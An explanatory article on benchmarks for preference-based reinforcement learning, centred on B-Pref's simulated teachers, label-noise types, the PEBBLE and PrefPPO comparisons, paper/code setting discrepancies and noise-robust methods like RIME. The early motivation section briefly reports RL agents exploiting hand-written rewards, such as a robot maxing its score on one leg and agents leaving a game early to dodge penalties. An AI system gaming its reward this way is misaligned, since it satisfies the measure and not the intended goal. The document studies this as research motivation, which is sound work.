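# Benchmarks for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Teachers, Label Noise, Query Budgets, Tasks and Statistics

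## How agents learn from preferences, and why methods are hard to compare

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a hand-written reward function. A benchmark for preference-based methods fixes the tasks, the source of the judgements and the scoring, so that researchers can compare methods. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark made up of four simulated robot tasks and a set of programs that imitate fallible human judges.

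Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints), chooses an action (the torque on each joint) and receives a number, the reward. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, normally discounted so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is just under 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

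All of this assumes a good reward function, which is hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that leave a game early to avoid a penalty. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged robot called Walker reached the maximum score on the benchmark's hand-written reward while walking on one leg. When it was trained with 200 comparisons from a human instead of that reward, it learned to walk on both legs.

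Two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011. Kaufmann and colleagues use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a term familiar from language models, for a broader category that also includes learning from ratings, corrections and advice.

### The learning loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, and both of the methods that B-Pref tests follow their procedure. It runs in a cycle:

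1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and the program stores the experience.
2. From the stored experience the program cuts segments, which are clips of a fixed number H of consecutive states and actions, and pairs them up. One such pair is a query. In B-Pref, H is 50 for the walking tasks and 25 for the robot-arm tasks.
3. A teacher, which can be a person, a program or a language model, answers with a preference label: (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal. The teacher may also skip a query, which then yields no label.
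4. The program fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the labels gathered so far.
5. The agent trains to maximise the reward model's output, and the cycle starts again.

In most experiments the task has a reward function, called the true reward, but the learner never sees it. Researchers use it to score the trained agent and, when the teacher is a program, to generate the teacher's answers.

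Fitting the reward model takes some link between rewards, which the network outputs, and choices, which the teacher makes. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over the H steps of segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

or, equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal R(A) − R(B). Fitting becomes a classification problem with the cross-entropy loss, which the program averages over the labels:

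loss = − y(A) · ln P(A preferred to B) − y(B) · ln P(B preferred to A)

where (y(A), y(B)) is the label.

Suppose the reward model gives segment A a summed reward of 2 and segment B a summed reward of 1. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the teacher prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the teacher prefers B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the gap between R(A) and R(B), and its size is 0.27 for a label that widens the gap and 0.73 for one that narrows it. If A is the right answer, a single wrong label on this query therefore offsets nearly three right ones, and the ratio gets worse as the model grows more confident in A. This is one reason it matters so much whether a benchmark's teacher makes mistakes.

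The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change its predictions if the segments have the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to zero mean and constant spread before the agent trains on them.

The labels teach the reward model to rank pairs of clips, but the agent then uses it to search for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour unlike anything in those clips. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies. The cycle partly remedies this, since each round shows the teacher the agent's newest behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead asked all the queries at the start of training, some of the resulting agents in the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played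 endless volleys.

### Online and offline settings

The loop just described is the online setting, where the agent gathers new experience while it learns. Under the strict definition of the offline setting in *Beyond Reward* (2023), the agent may not act in the environment during training and has only a fixed dataset, with an expert's labels on some pairs of trajectories. The program fits a reward model to those labels, uses it to assign a reward to every step in the dataset, and runs a standard offline algorithm on the result.

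Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, but some still choose which pairs to have labelled. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses labels that crowdworkers and earlier studies had already supplied, so it has no control over which pairs they cover. In *OPRIDE* (2026) and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the learner picks the pairs to ask about. Two "offline" results can therefore differ in whether they depend on query selection. Offline comparisons do remove differences in exploration, since every method learns from the same experience. In B-Pref, an online benchmark, exploration still affects the results.

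### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also wrote B-Pref, with Anca Dragan, and one of the two methods they tested in it was their own. Both methods fit the reward model as described above, and they differ mainly in how the agent learns from it.

Both must handle a reward that keeps changing. Each new batch of labels alters the reward model, so behaviour that scored well under the old model may score badly under the new one. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience the current policy has just produced. PrefPPO re-implements their method with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO collects a batch of experience, estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and makes the better actions more likely, clipping the size of the change. It then discards the batch,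 which avoids reusing old rewards but means it needs a great deal of new experience.

PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. This means SAC needs far less new experience than on-policy algorithms, but the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. If a step had a reward of 0.8 when it entered the buffer, it keeps that reward even if the current model would assign it 0.1, and the agent continues to learn from a mix of outdated rewards. To prevent this, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer after each update of the reward model, which requires no new queries or experience.

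PEBBLE also has the agent explore without feedback before the first query, because an untrained agent moves at random and a teacher can convey very little by comparing two clips of random movement. The reward during this phase is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already in the buffer, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In the original experiments this phase lasted 10,000 steps.

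### What a reported gain can mean

The comparison in the PEBBLE paper shows how hard it is to tell which part of a method produced a gain. On three walking and running tasks, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC trained directly on the true reward. PrefPPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. But PEBBLE differed from PrefPPO in the reinforcement learning algorithm, the exploration phase and the rule for choosing queries.

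Lee and colleagues tested the effect of PEBBLE's components on one task, a four-legged walker called Quadruped. Relabelling the buffer improved performance considerably, and pre-training improved it further. They also added the exploration phase to PrefPPO, which then did better on Quadruped and Walker. Part of the original gap between PEBBLE and PrefPPO therefore came from a component that any method could use.

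The effect of the underlying algorithm is harder to separate out. In an invented example, PPO reaches a return of 400 when trained on the true reward, and SAC reaches 900. A preference-based method built on PPO reaches 380, and another built on SAC reaches 810. The SAC-based method has more than twice the return of the PPO-based one, but it recovers only 90% of what SAC achieves on the true reward, while the PPO-based method recovers 95% of what PPO achieves. The SAC-based method is the better choice for someone who wants a walking robot, but its higher return is not evidence that its reward learner is better.

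Query selection is a third possible source of differences between methods, and its effect varies. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs helped on Quadruped but not on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for teachers whose preferences conflict, improved only modestly when it picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered significantly more. If a paper introduces a new selection rule and also lengthens the clips, most of the improvement it reports may therefore come from the longer clips.

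Results also depend on the teacher. A method that fits every label closely could do very well when all labels are correct and badly when one in ten is wrong, and a test with an error-free teacher would not reveal this. Chance matters too, because training starts from a random seed and the same method can produce quite different results from different seeds. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs on the robotics tasks and three on the Atari games when the teacher was a program, but had a single run for each task with human labels. Scores also depend on how the runs are summarised. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier papers either gave no details of how they computed their scores or used the highest point of the averaged curve, which can inflate performance.

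The obvious way to compare methods fairly is to hold everything constant except the idea being tested. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave the exploration phase and the same query-selection rule to every method, including the SAC and PPO agents that trained on the true reward. Some differences remained. PrefPPO's exploration phase lasted 32,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for PEBBLE, and the team tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each task. This is fair to both methods, but it means the results compare whole tuned systems rather than reward learners alone.

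Later papers follow some of these practices. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its method on PEBBLE and runs the PEBBLE baseline from B-Pref's public code with identical settings, so the comparison is about as closely controlled as such comparisons get. *SENIOR* (2025) gives every competitor PEBBLE's pre-training and reports close to 100% success at a door-locking task with 250 labels, where the others needed 1,000 or more. But SENIOR changes both how queries are chosen and how the agent explores, so this comparison alone doesn't show which change reduced the number of labels needed.

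### The gap B-Pref was built to fill

Lee and colleagues gave two reasons for building B-Pref. One was the lack of a shared benchmark for comparing full preference-learning methods on complex robot tasks across papers. Reinforcement learning already had benchmarks for offline data, safety and generalisation to new environments, and preference learning had DERAIL, a small suite of diagnostic tasks.

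The other reason was the teacher. People are too slow for a benchmark that researchers want to rerun for every new idea, and nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, so there is nothing to score the agent against. A simulated teacher, which answers from the task's true reward, solves both problems. The earlier papers had mostly used a perfect one, which always picks the segment with the higher true reward. Christiano's team and the PEBBLE team also ran experiments with human trainers, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared human labels with synthetic ones and attributed a poor result in one game, Montezuma's Revenge, to the game's high sensitivity to labelling errors. Researchers therefore knew that labels could be wrong, but they lacked a standard, repeatable way to introduce errors in an experiment. B-Pref offered one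 by building specific flaws into the simulated teacher.

B-Pref was meant to break the habit of assuming an error-free simulated teacher, but the habit persists. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses such a teacher and calls this standard practice. *SPEAR* (2026) criticizes many systems and benchmarks for assuming one, and calls the resulting training regime unrealistic. By contrast, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from B-Pref's flawed teachers and adds new kinds of error.

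Designing a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning means choosing the teacher, the errors the teacher makes, the number of queries each method may use, the tasks the agent faces, and how to compute a score from a few runs.

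## How B-Pref simulates a teacher

Lee and colleagues built all of B-Pref's teachers from one program, SimTeacher. It has five settings: a skip threshold, an equality threshold, a rationality constant, a discount factor and a probability of making a mistake. For each query, SimTeacher adds up the true reward over each segment and turns the two totals into a preference, a tie or no answer. One combination of settings makes its judgments perfect, and changing any setting from there introduces a flaw.

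### From two segments to a label

SimTeacher works through four steps in a fixed order.

1. **Skip test.** If both segments have a total true reward below the skip threshold δ_skip, the program discards the query. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth judging in either clip.
2. **Equality test.** If the two totals differ by less than the equality threshold δ_equal, the answer is a tie, (0.5, 0.5).
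3. **Choice.** Otherwise the program draws a preference at random from a Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings, β and γ.
4. **Flip.** With probability ε, the program reverses the preference it has just drawn. This stands for a slip, such as pressing the wrong key.

The formula in the third step is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · G(A)) / (exp(β · G(A)) + exp(β · G(B)))

where G(A) is the sum over the H steps of segment A of γ^(H−t) · r_t, and r_t is the true reward at step t. The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the segment with the higher G. The discount factor γ controls the teacher's memory. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, and below 1 the early steps count for less. (The agent's own discount factor works in the other direction, by shrinking rewards that lie in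 the future.)

Suppose segment A has a total reward of 20 and segment B a total of 18, with both thresholds at 1, β = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1. At least one total is above 1, so the program doesn't skip the query, and the gap of 2 is too large for a tie. The program then uses the Bradley-Terry model to pick A with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. It flips the label with probability 0.1, so the final label is A with probability 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.80, and is wrong about one time in five.

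The order of the steps matters when a teacher has several flaws. A pair with totals of 0.6 and 0.7 would count as a tie under the equality test, but the skip test comes first and removes the pair. The flip affects only queries that reach the last step, so a mistake never turns a tie into a preference. The first two tests ignore γ and use the undiscounted totals.

### Six teachers, one flaw at a time

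B-Pref has six standard combinations of settings:

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | δ_skip | δ_equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Oracle is the error-free teacher used in earlier papers. The other five teachers each differ from it in one setting, so a change in the agent's score relative to Oracle can be attributed to that setting. Lee and colleagues concede that each flaw alone may not match how real people behave, but point out that anyone can combine them.

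Testing the teacher's flaws one at a time avoids interactions that can be easy to miss when flaws are combined. For example, if segment A earns 0.1 more than segment B at each of 50 steps, the total gap is 5, and a teacher with β = 1 and γ = 1 picks the wrong segment 0.7% of the time. If γ drops to 0.9, the weights of the 50 steps add up to about 10 instead of 50, so the gap shrinks to about 1 and the error rate rises to 27%. The discount is meant to model short-sightedness, but with a finite β it also makes the teacher far more random.

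Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers at random, but on different queries. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a stochastic teacher errs mostly on close comparisons, while a mistaken one corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike and so produces labels "that no reward function can explain". Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Over many queries, a Mistake teacher with ε = 0.1 picks the better segment 90% of the time in each of the three pairings, which gives log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, for each. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over C must be the sum of the other two, or about 4.4, so no set of rewards can produce all three rates. Stoc's answers do come from a Bradley-Terry model, so with enough labels a flexible reward model could in principle match them.

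The Myopic teacher has no randomness. With γ = 0.9, the last step of a segment has weight 1, the step before it 0.9, and the first of 50 steps only 0.006. The last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. Suppose that in segment A a robot walks well, earning 0.6 per step for 40 steps, and then stumbles, earning 0.2 per step for the last ten. In segment B it earns 0.3 per step for 40 steps and 0.6 for the last ten. The totals are 26 and 18, so Oracle prefers A. The discounted totals are 3.4 and 4.9, so Myopic prefers B. Repeating the query would expose a Mistake teacher's random errors, but not this error, because Myopic would give the same answer every time.

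The teacher is less short-sighted on the robot-arm tasks, where segments are shorter, at 25 steps. The last ten steps carry 70% of the weight, but they also make up 40% of the segment, so the judgement is closer to one based on the whole segment. The same γ therefore makes the teacher less short-sighted on some tasks than on others.

### A threshold that moves with the agent

Skip and Equal need thresholds in units of reward, and the scale of the reward differs from task to task. A threshold that produces a few ties on one task might turn every query into a tie on another. Lee and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the agent's own performance:

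δ = (H / T) × R_avg × 0.1

Here T is the number of steps in an episode (one complete attempt at the task), and R_avg is the average return of the current policy. The product of the first two factors is the reward the agent currently earns in an average segment, so the threshold is a tenth of that.

With H = 50, T = 1,000 and an average return of 500, an average segment earns 25 and the threshold is 2.5. Equal reports a tie when the two segments' totals are less than 2.5 apart, and Skip discards a query when both totals are below 2.5. The threshold rises with the average return, from 0.5 at a return of 100 to 4.5 at 900.

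Because the threshold grows as the agent improves, methods that learn at different speeds get different teachers. In an invented example, PEBBLE has reached a return of 800 and PrefPPO a return of 300, so their thresholds are 4 and 1.5. Both query a pair of segments with totals of 20 and 23. The totals differ by 3, so PEBBLE's Equal teacher reports a tie, while PrefPPO's prefers the second segment. If tie labels help the reward model, the method that is ahead may benefit more, and part of its lead under the Equal teacher would then be due to the teacher.

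A fixed threshold for each task would remove this difference but create a worse problem early in training. An agent with a return of 20 earns about 1 per segment, so a Skip teacher with a fixed threshold of 2.5 would discard nearly all of the agent's queries. With almost no labels, the agent might never improve enough to get more. The adaptive threshold is a reasonable way to avoid this, but a comparison that uses it should also report how many ties and skips each method received.

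The formula also works only when returns are positive, as they are on B-Pref's tasks. Many other tasks give a penalty at each step. For an agent with an average return of −500, the threshold would be −2.5. The absolute difference between two totals is never negative, so Equal would never report a tie and would behave exactly like Oracle. Skip would discard almost every query, since an average segment would total −25, far below the threshold. Researchers must shift the rewards or redefine the threshold before using these teachers on such tasks.

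### Why β = 1 is not one level of noise

Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds to the reward scale but left the Stoc teacher's rationality constant, β, at 1 on every task. The effect of β depends on the reward scale just as much, because β multiplies a difference in reward.

B-Pref takes its simulated robot tasks from two collections, the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and Meta-World. Walker and Quadruped come from DMControl, and Button Press and Sweep Into come from Meta-World. In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The reward per step goes up to 1 in DMControl and up to 10 in Meta-World, so the largest possible total is 50 for a 50-step DMControl segment and 250 for a 25-step Meta-World segment.

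Now take two segments whose totals differ by a given share of that maximum, and compute how often a teacher with β = 1 picks the worse one:

| Gap as share of the maximum | DMControl gap | DMControl error rate | Meta-World gap | Meta-World error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 27% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.7% | 25 | about 1 in 10^11 |

When the gap between two segments is 10% of the maximum, the Stoc teacher makes about seven mistakes per thousand queries on Walker and practically none on Button Press. On the Meta-World tasks, it can make frequent mistakes only when two segments are almost equally good, and those mistakes do little harm. If a method scores as well with Stoc as with Oracle on Button Press, the reason may therefore be that Stoc made almost no serious mistakes.

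Setting β to 0.2 on Meta-World would give the same error rates as β = 1 on DMControl for the same relative gaps. Even after this correction, equal β does not guarantee equal error rates, because they also depend on two design choices in the method.

The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the length of the segments and on which pairs the method asks about. If one behaviour earns 0.1 more per step than another, the gap in total reward is 2.5 over 25 steps, 5 over 50 steps and 10 over 100 steps, which gives error rates of 7.6%, 0.7% and 0.005%. A method that uses longer segments therefore gets more accurate labels even if its learning algorithm is no better, which could make it look robust to noise. If a selection rule favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, and their true total rewards are also close, the teacher will err more often than it would on random pairs.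 These extra errors could partly cancel the benefit of a good selection rule.

The simplest safeguard is to count the wrong labels. The simulation has the true reward, so researchers can compare each Stoc label with the label Oracle would give and report the share that differ for each task and method. They can then adjust β until that share is similar across tasks.

### PEBBLE and PrefPPO under the six teachers

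In the main B-Pref experiment, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO on all four tasks with each of the six teachers, ten times per combination. The query budget was at most 2,000 on the walking tasks and, for PEBBLE, up to 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks. They scored the walking agents by normalised return (the agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward) and the robot-arm agents by success rate. They summarised the ten runs by the mean of the middle half of the scores.

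PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, with especially large leads on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The written results don't discuss Myopic, although its labels can also contradict the true reward.

The drop under Mistake is large for such a modest error rate, about 100 wrong labels in a budget of 1,000 queries. Unlike Stoc, Mistake can reverse obvious comparisons, such as one between a walking robot and a fallen one. The reward model usually predicts the preference in such pairs with high confidence, and wrong labels do the most damage when its confidence is high.

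Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a common remedy that replaces each label y with 0.9y + 0.05. A label of (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05), so the reward model's loss no longer keeps falling as its predictions approach certainty. They tested smoothing with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 queries to the Mistake teacher, and found a marginal improvement averaged over five runs. Smoothing softens right and wrong labels by the same amount, so a wrong label still trains the reward model toward the wrong preference, and smoothing doesn't help identify which labels are wrong. One task and one budget are too little evidence to dismiss smoothing in general, but they do show that it isn't an easy fix for label noise.

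On Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than Oracle, even though Oracle's preferences are perfect. An Oracle score is therefore not an upper limit on what a method can reach with other teachers.

Lee and colleagues offer no explanation, but the loss function suggests one for Equal. An Oracle label records only which segment was better. Reward totals of 20.0 and 20.1 therefore produce the same label as totals of 5 and 40, and in both cases the loss keeps pushing the reward model to widen the gap between its predicted totals. The loss for a tie label is lowest when the predicted totals are equal, so it pushes the model to narrow the gap. If the model currently gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, the loss has a slope of 0.27 toward a wider gap under an Oracle label for A, and 0.23 toward a narrower gap under a tie label. On nearly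 equal pairs, the tie label is closer to the truth, so Equal's labels contain some information about the size of the difference that Oracle's omit.

An explanation for Skip is harder to give, because B-Pref contains two descriptions of what this teacher does.

### Where the paper and its code differ

In the algorithm and the definitions, Skip discards a query when both segments have low totals. In the discussion of the results, Lee and colleagues describe a different rule, in which Skip skips queries "with similar behaviors". With a threshold of 2.5, the defined Skip teacher answers a query with totals of 30.0 and 30.1, even though they are similar. It discards a query with totals of 0.2 and 2.4 because both are below the threshold, although one total is twelve times the other.

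The difference matters for explaining the Quadruped result. If Skip removes pairs of poor clips, the result suggests that the reward model learns little from comparing two failures. If it removes similar pairs, the explanation is the same as for Equal: near-ties are harmful when the teacher has to pick a winner. The formal definition is the better guide because it appears in both the algorithm and the text, and *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, restates the rule in that form.

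The paper also gives conflicting values of ε for the Mistake teacher. The main text sets it to 0.1, but the appendix lists it as 0, which would make Mistake identical to Oracle. The 0 is almost certainly an error. The README that Lee and colleagues published with their code has 0.1, and the results also support that value, since with ε at 0 the Mistake teacher could have hurt either method only by chance. Someone who copied the appendix settings would run Oracle twice and wrongly conclude that their method was unaffected by mistakes.

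The code's other settings match the paper's, apart from two differences in notation. The README lists Stoc as "Noisy teacher" and uses a β of −1 in place of infinity for the error-free case. Under the formula, a β of −1 would describe a teacher who usually prefers the worse segment, so a researcher who copied the value into their own code without treating −1 as a special case would get mostly reversed labels.

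For Skip and Equal, the README's value of 0.1 is the multiplier in the adaptive threshold, not the threshold itself. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, the teacher would report ties only when two totals are less than 0.1 apart, making it nearly the same as Oracle. The adaptive threshold is 2.5 for an agent with a return of 500.

### How later papers use these teachers

Papers still use B-Pref's teachers, though often only some of them. *SENIOR* used an error-free teacher on six Meta-World tasks so that its experiments would run quickly. *Residual Reward Models*, which gives robots prior knowledge so that they need fewer labels, used Stoc and Mistake, and tested a flip rate of 0.15 as well as 0.1. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* gives B-Pref's teachers errors that depend on particular features of the segments.

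The most thorough adaptation is in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who simulated 30 users with different tastes, such as for speed or stability, and sorted them into a few groups, each with its own reward model and policy. Each user labelled single 50-step segments from a fixed dataset as good or bad, rather than comparing pairs. The program scored each segment between 0 and 1 according to that user's tastes and labelled it good if the score was above 0.5.

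All five flaws had to change to fit this format. Mistake still flips the label, and Myopic still gives more weight to the end of the clip. Equal assigns a label of 0.5 when the score is within 0.1 or 0.2 of the cut-off, depending on the noise level. These distances can be fixed because all scores share the same scale. Skip changed the most, because there is no second segment and no agent in training. The program instead drops labels at random, with a probability of 10% or 25%. B-Pref's Skip removes uninformative queries, which can help the learner, while random removal only leaves it with less data, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

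Stoc became a comparison between the segment's score and the cut-off:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (score − 0.5)))

Kim and colleagues kept β = 1 for their lower noise level, as in B-Pref, but here a score can be at most 0.5 away from the cut-off. Even a perfect segment, with a score of 1, has only a 62% probability of being labelled "good", so the stochastic teacher gets at least 38% of its labels wrong, and close to half when the score is near 0.5. On Meta-World, the same β gave an error rate of about 1 in 10^11 for a gap of a tenth of the maximum.

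Kim and colleagues also mixed the flaws instead of using one at a time. For each label, the program picks one of the five flaws at random and applies it. This altered 16% of the labels at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher one. The method's advantage over its competitors largely persisted at both levels in results averaged over three random draws of user preferences.

Readers learn much more about the noise from the reported share of altered labels than from the β value. The share doesn't show which flaw altered the labels, but readers can partly work that out from the settings. At the lower level, the stochastic flaw applies to a fifth of the labels and changes at least 38% of those, or at least 7.5% of all labels. Nearly half of the altered labels, and possibly more, therefore come from the stochastic flaw alone. The experiment mainly tests near-random answers, with smaller amounts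 of the other four flaws.

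## Kinds of label error and how methods cope with them

The harm from label errors depends on which labels are wrong, so two teachers that each get a fifth of their labels wrong can do very different amounts of harm. B-Pref's Mistake teacher makes uniform errors, flipping every label with the same probability. The Stoc teacher makes errors on close comparisons, and these become rarer as the gap in true reward between the segments grows. Feature-dependent errors vary with visible properties of the segments, such as how alike they look or how violently the robot moves. Several annotators with different habits can also disagree about the same pair.

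### What uniform flips do to the labels

Let P be the probability that a teacher prefers segment A before any flip, and ε the probability of a flip. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the teacher prefers A and the label stays as it is, with probability (1 − ε)P, or the teacher prefers B and the label flips, with probability ε(1 − P). The sum is

P_observed = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

With ε = 0.1, this gives:

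| P before flips | Log-odds | P after flips | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.892 | 2.1 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.9 | 2.2 |

As long as ε is below 0.5, a pair with a higher P before the flips also has a higher P after them, and the better segment still wins more than half the time. But the flips shrink the log-odds unevenly. At ε = 0.1, close pairs lose about a fifth of their log-odds, while clear pairs lose more than half because no log-odds can exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. This can matter even when every pair of segments stays in the right order, because the agent adds up rewards over a whole episode. If the reward model underestimates the best segments, a consistently mediocre episode may outscore one that mixes excellent and poor stretches.

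The extreme case is an otherwise error-free teacher whose labels are flipped at random. If 10% are flipped, the better segment wins 90% of the time whatever the gap, and no set of rewards can reproduce that, as shown earlier for the Mistake teacher. The reward model has to compromise. Suppose segments A, B and C rank in that order and the teacher labels the three pairs equally often. The loss is lowest when the model scores A 1.63 above B and B 1.63 above C. The model then ranks the segments correctly, but it predicts 84% for the neighbouring pairs and 96% for A against C, where the labels show 90% for all three.

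All of this assumes plenty of labels. For a close pair, flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the average preference in the labels by 1 − 2ε but leaves their random scatter about the same. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², to 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. Preference-based methods usually have a few hundred or a few thousand labels, one per pair, so a flexible network can also memorise wrong labels.

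With ample data, reward models for language can still rank responses well when many training labels are unreliable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), one such model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of its training labels were arbitrary, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. If there were only two possible labels, making half of them arbitrary would make a quarter wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in offline robot learning, on four Quadruped tasks, every preference-based method also lost performance as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. It found that human labels in two robot-hand datasets contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time. Uniform flips at those rates would reverse the teacher's ranking, so either the labels are close to worthless or the annotators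 were judging something other than the true reward.

If the flip rate is known, a change to the loss removes its effect on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization, a way of training language models on preference labels, and the same algebra works for a reward model:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) · loss(label) − ε · loss(reversed label)) / (1 − 2ε)

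The earlier reward model, which gives A a 73% chance, has a loss of 0.31 on a label for A and 1.31 on a label for B. With ε = 0.1, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If A is the right answer, nine labels in ten are for A and one is for B, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as with no flips. But dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the random scatter, by a factor of five at ε = 0.4, and the formula is undefined at ε = 0.5. The correction is also valid only if the errors are uniform. The guide puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%, well below the rates in the robot-hand data.

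### Why close comparisons are cheaper to get wrong

When a teacher errs mostly on close comparisons, a high share of wrong labels can do fairly little harm, because an agent that prefers a behaviour worth 20.0 to one worth 20.1 loses very little.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) shows how the raw share of wrong labels can be misleading. The experiment drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model and kept them fixed throughout training, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless answers. The scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly less tight fit than without noise. This is a much better result than one would expect from uniform flips at ε = 0.336. However, the experiment tested scaling with model size, not a trained robot, so it doesn't show that an agent would have learned equally well.

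### How RIME filters and flips suspect labels

Correcting the loss treats all labels alike. *RIME*, which builds on PEBBLE, instead tries to find the individual labels that are wrong by computing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. For an ordinary preference label, this divergence is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer, so it is large when that probability is low.

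RIME bases its threshold for suspect labels on the smallest divergence a wrong label can have. Suppose the model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. Then it gives the right answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and the wrong answer at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it kept at the last update, and adds a margin to the resulting bound. The margin shrinks from three standard deviations of the divergences to one, so that the filter flags fewer labels early on, when new behaviour makes the model's predictions unreliable.

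With ρ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 2.85 at first and 1.85 later. The program therefore drops a label if the model gives it a probability below about 6% at first, or below about 16% later. But if the probability is below 0.1%, which corresponds to a divergence above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, the program reverses the label and trains on it.

This kind of filter relies on the reward model's predictions, which are uninformative before training. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward, so that it doesn't start learning from labels with random weights. This also reduces the drop in performance that PEBBLE suffers when it switches from exploration to learning from labels.

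Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with uniform label flips at five rates up to 30%, with ten runs each. Averaged over the rates, RIME reached a return of 838 on Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and a success rate of 86% on Button Press, compared with 50%. On Cheetah, RIME and PEBBLE scored nearly the same (602 and 605). Both the filter and the early training were necessary on Walker at the 30% rate, where the full method scored 741, compared with 457 without early training and 492 without the lower threshold.

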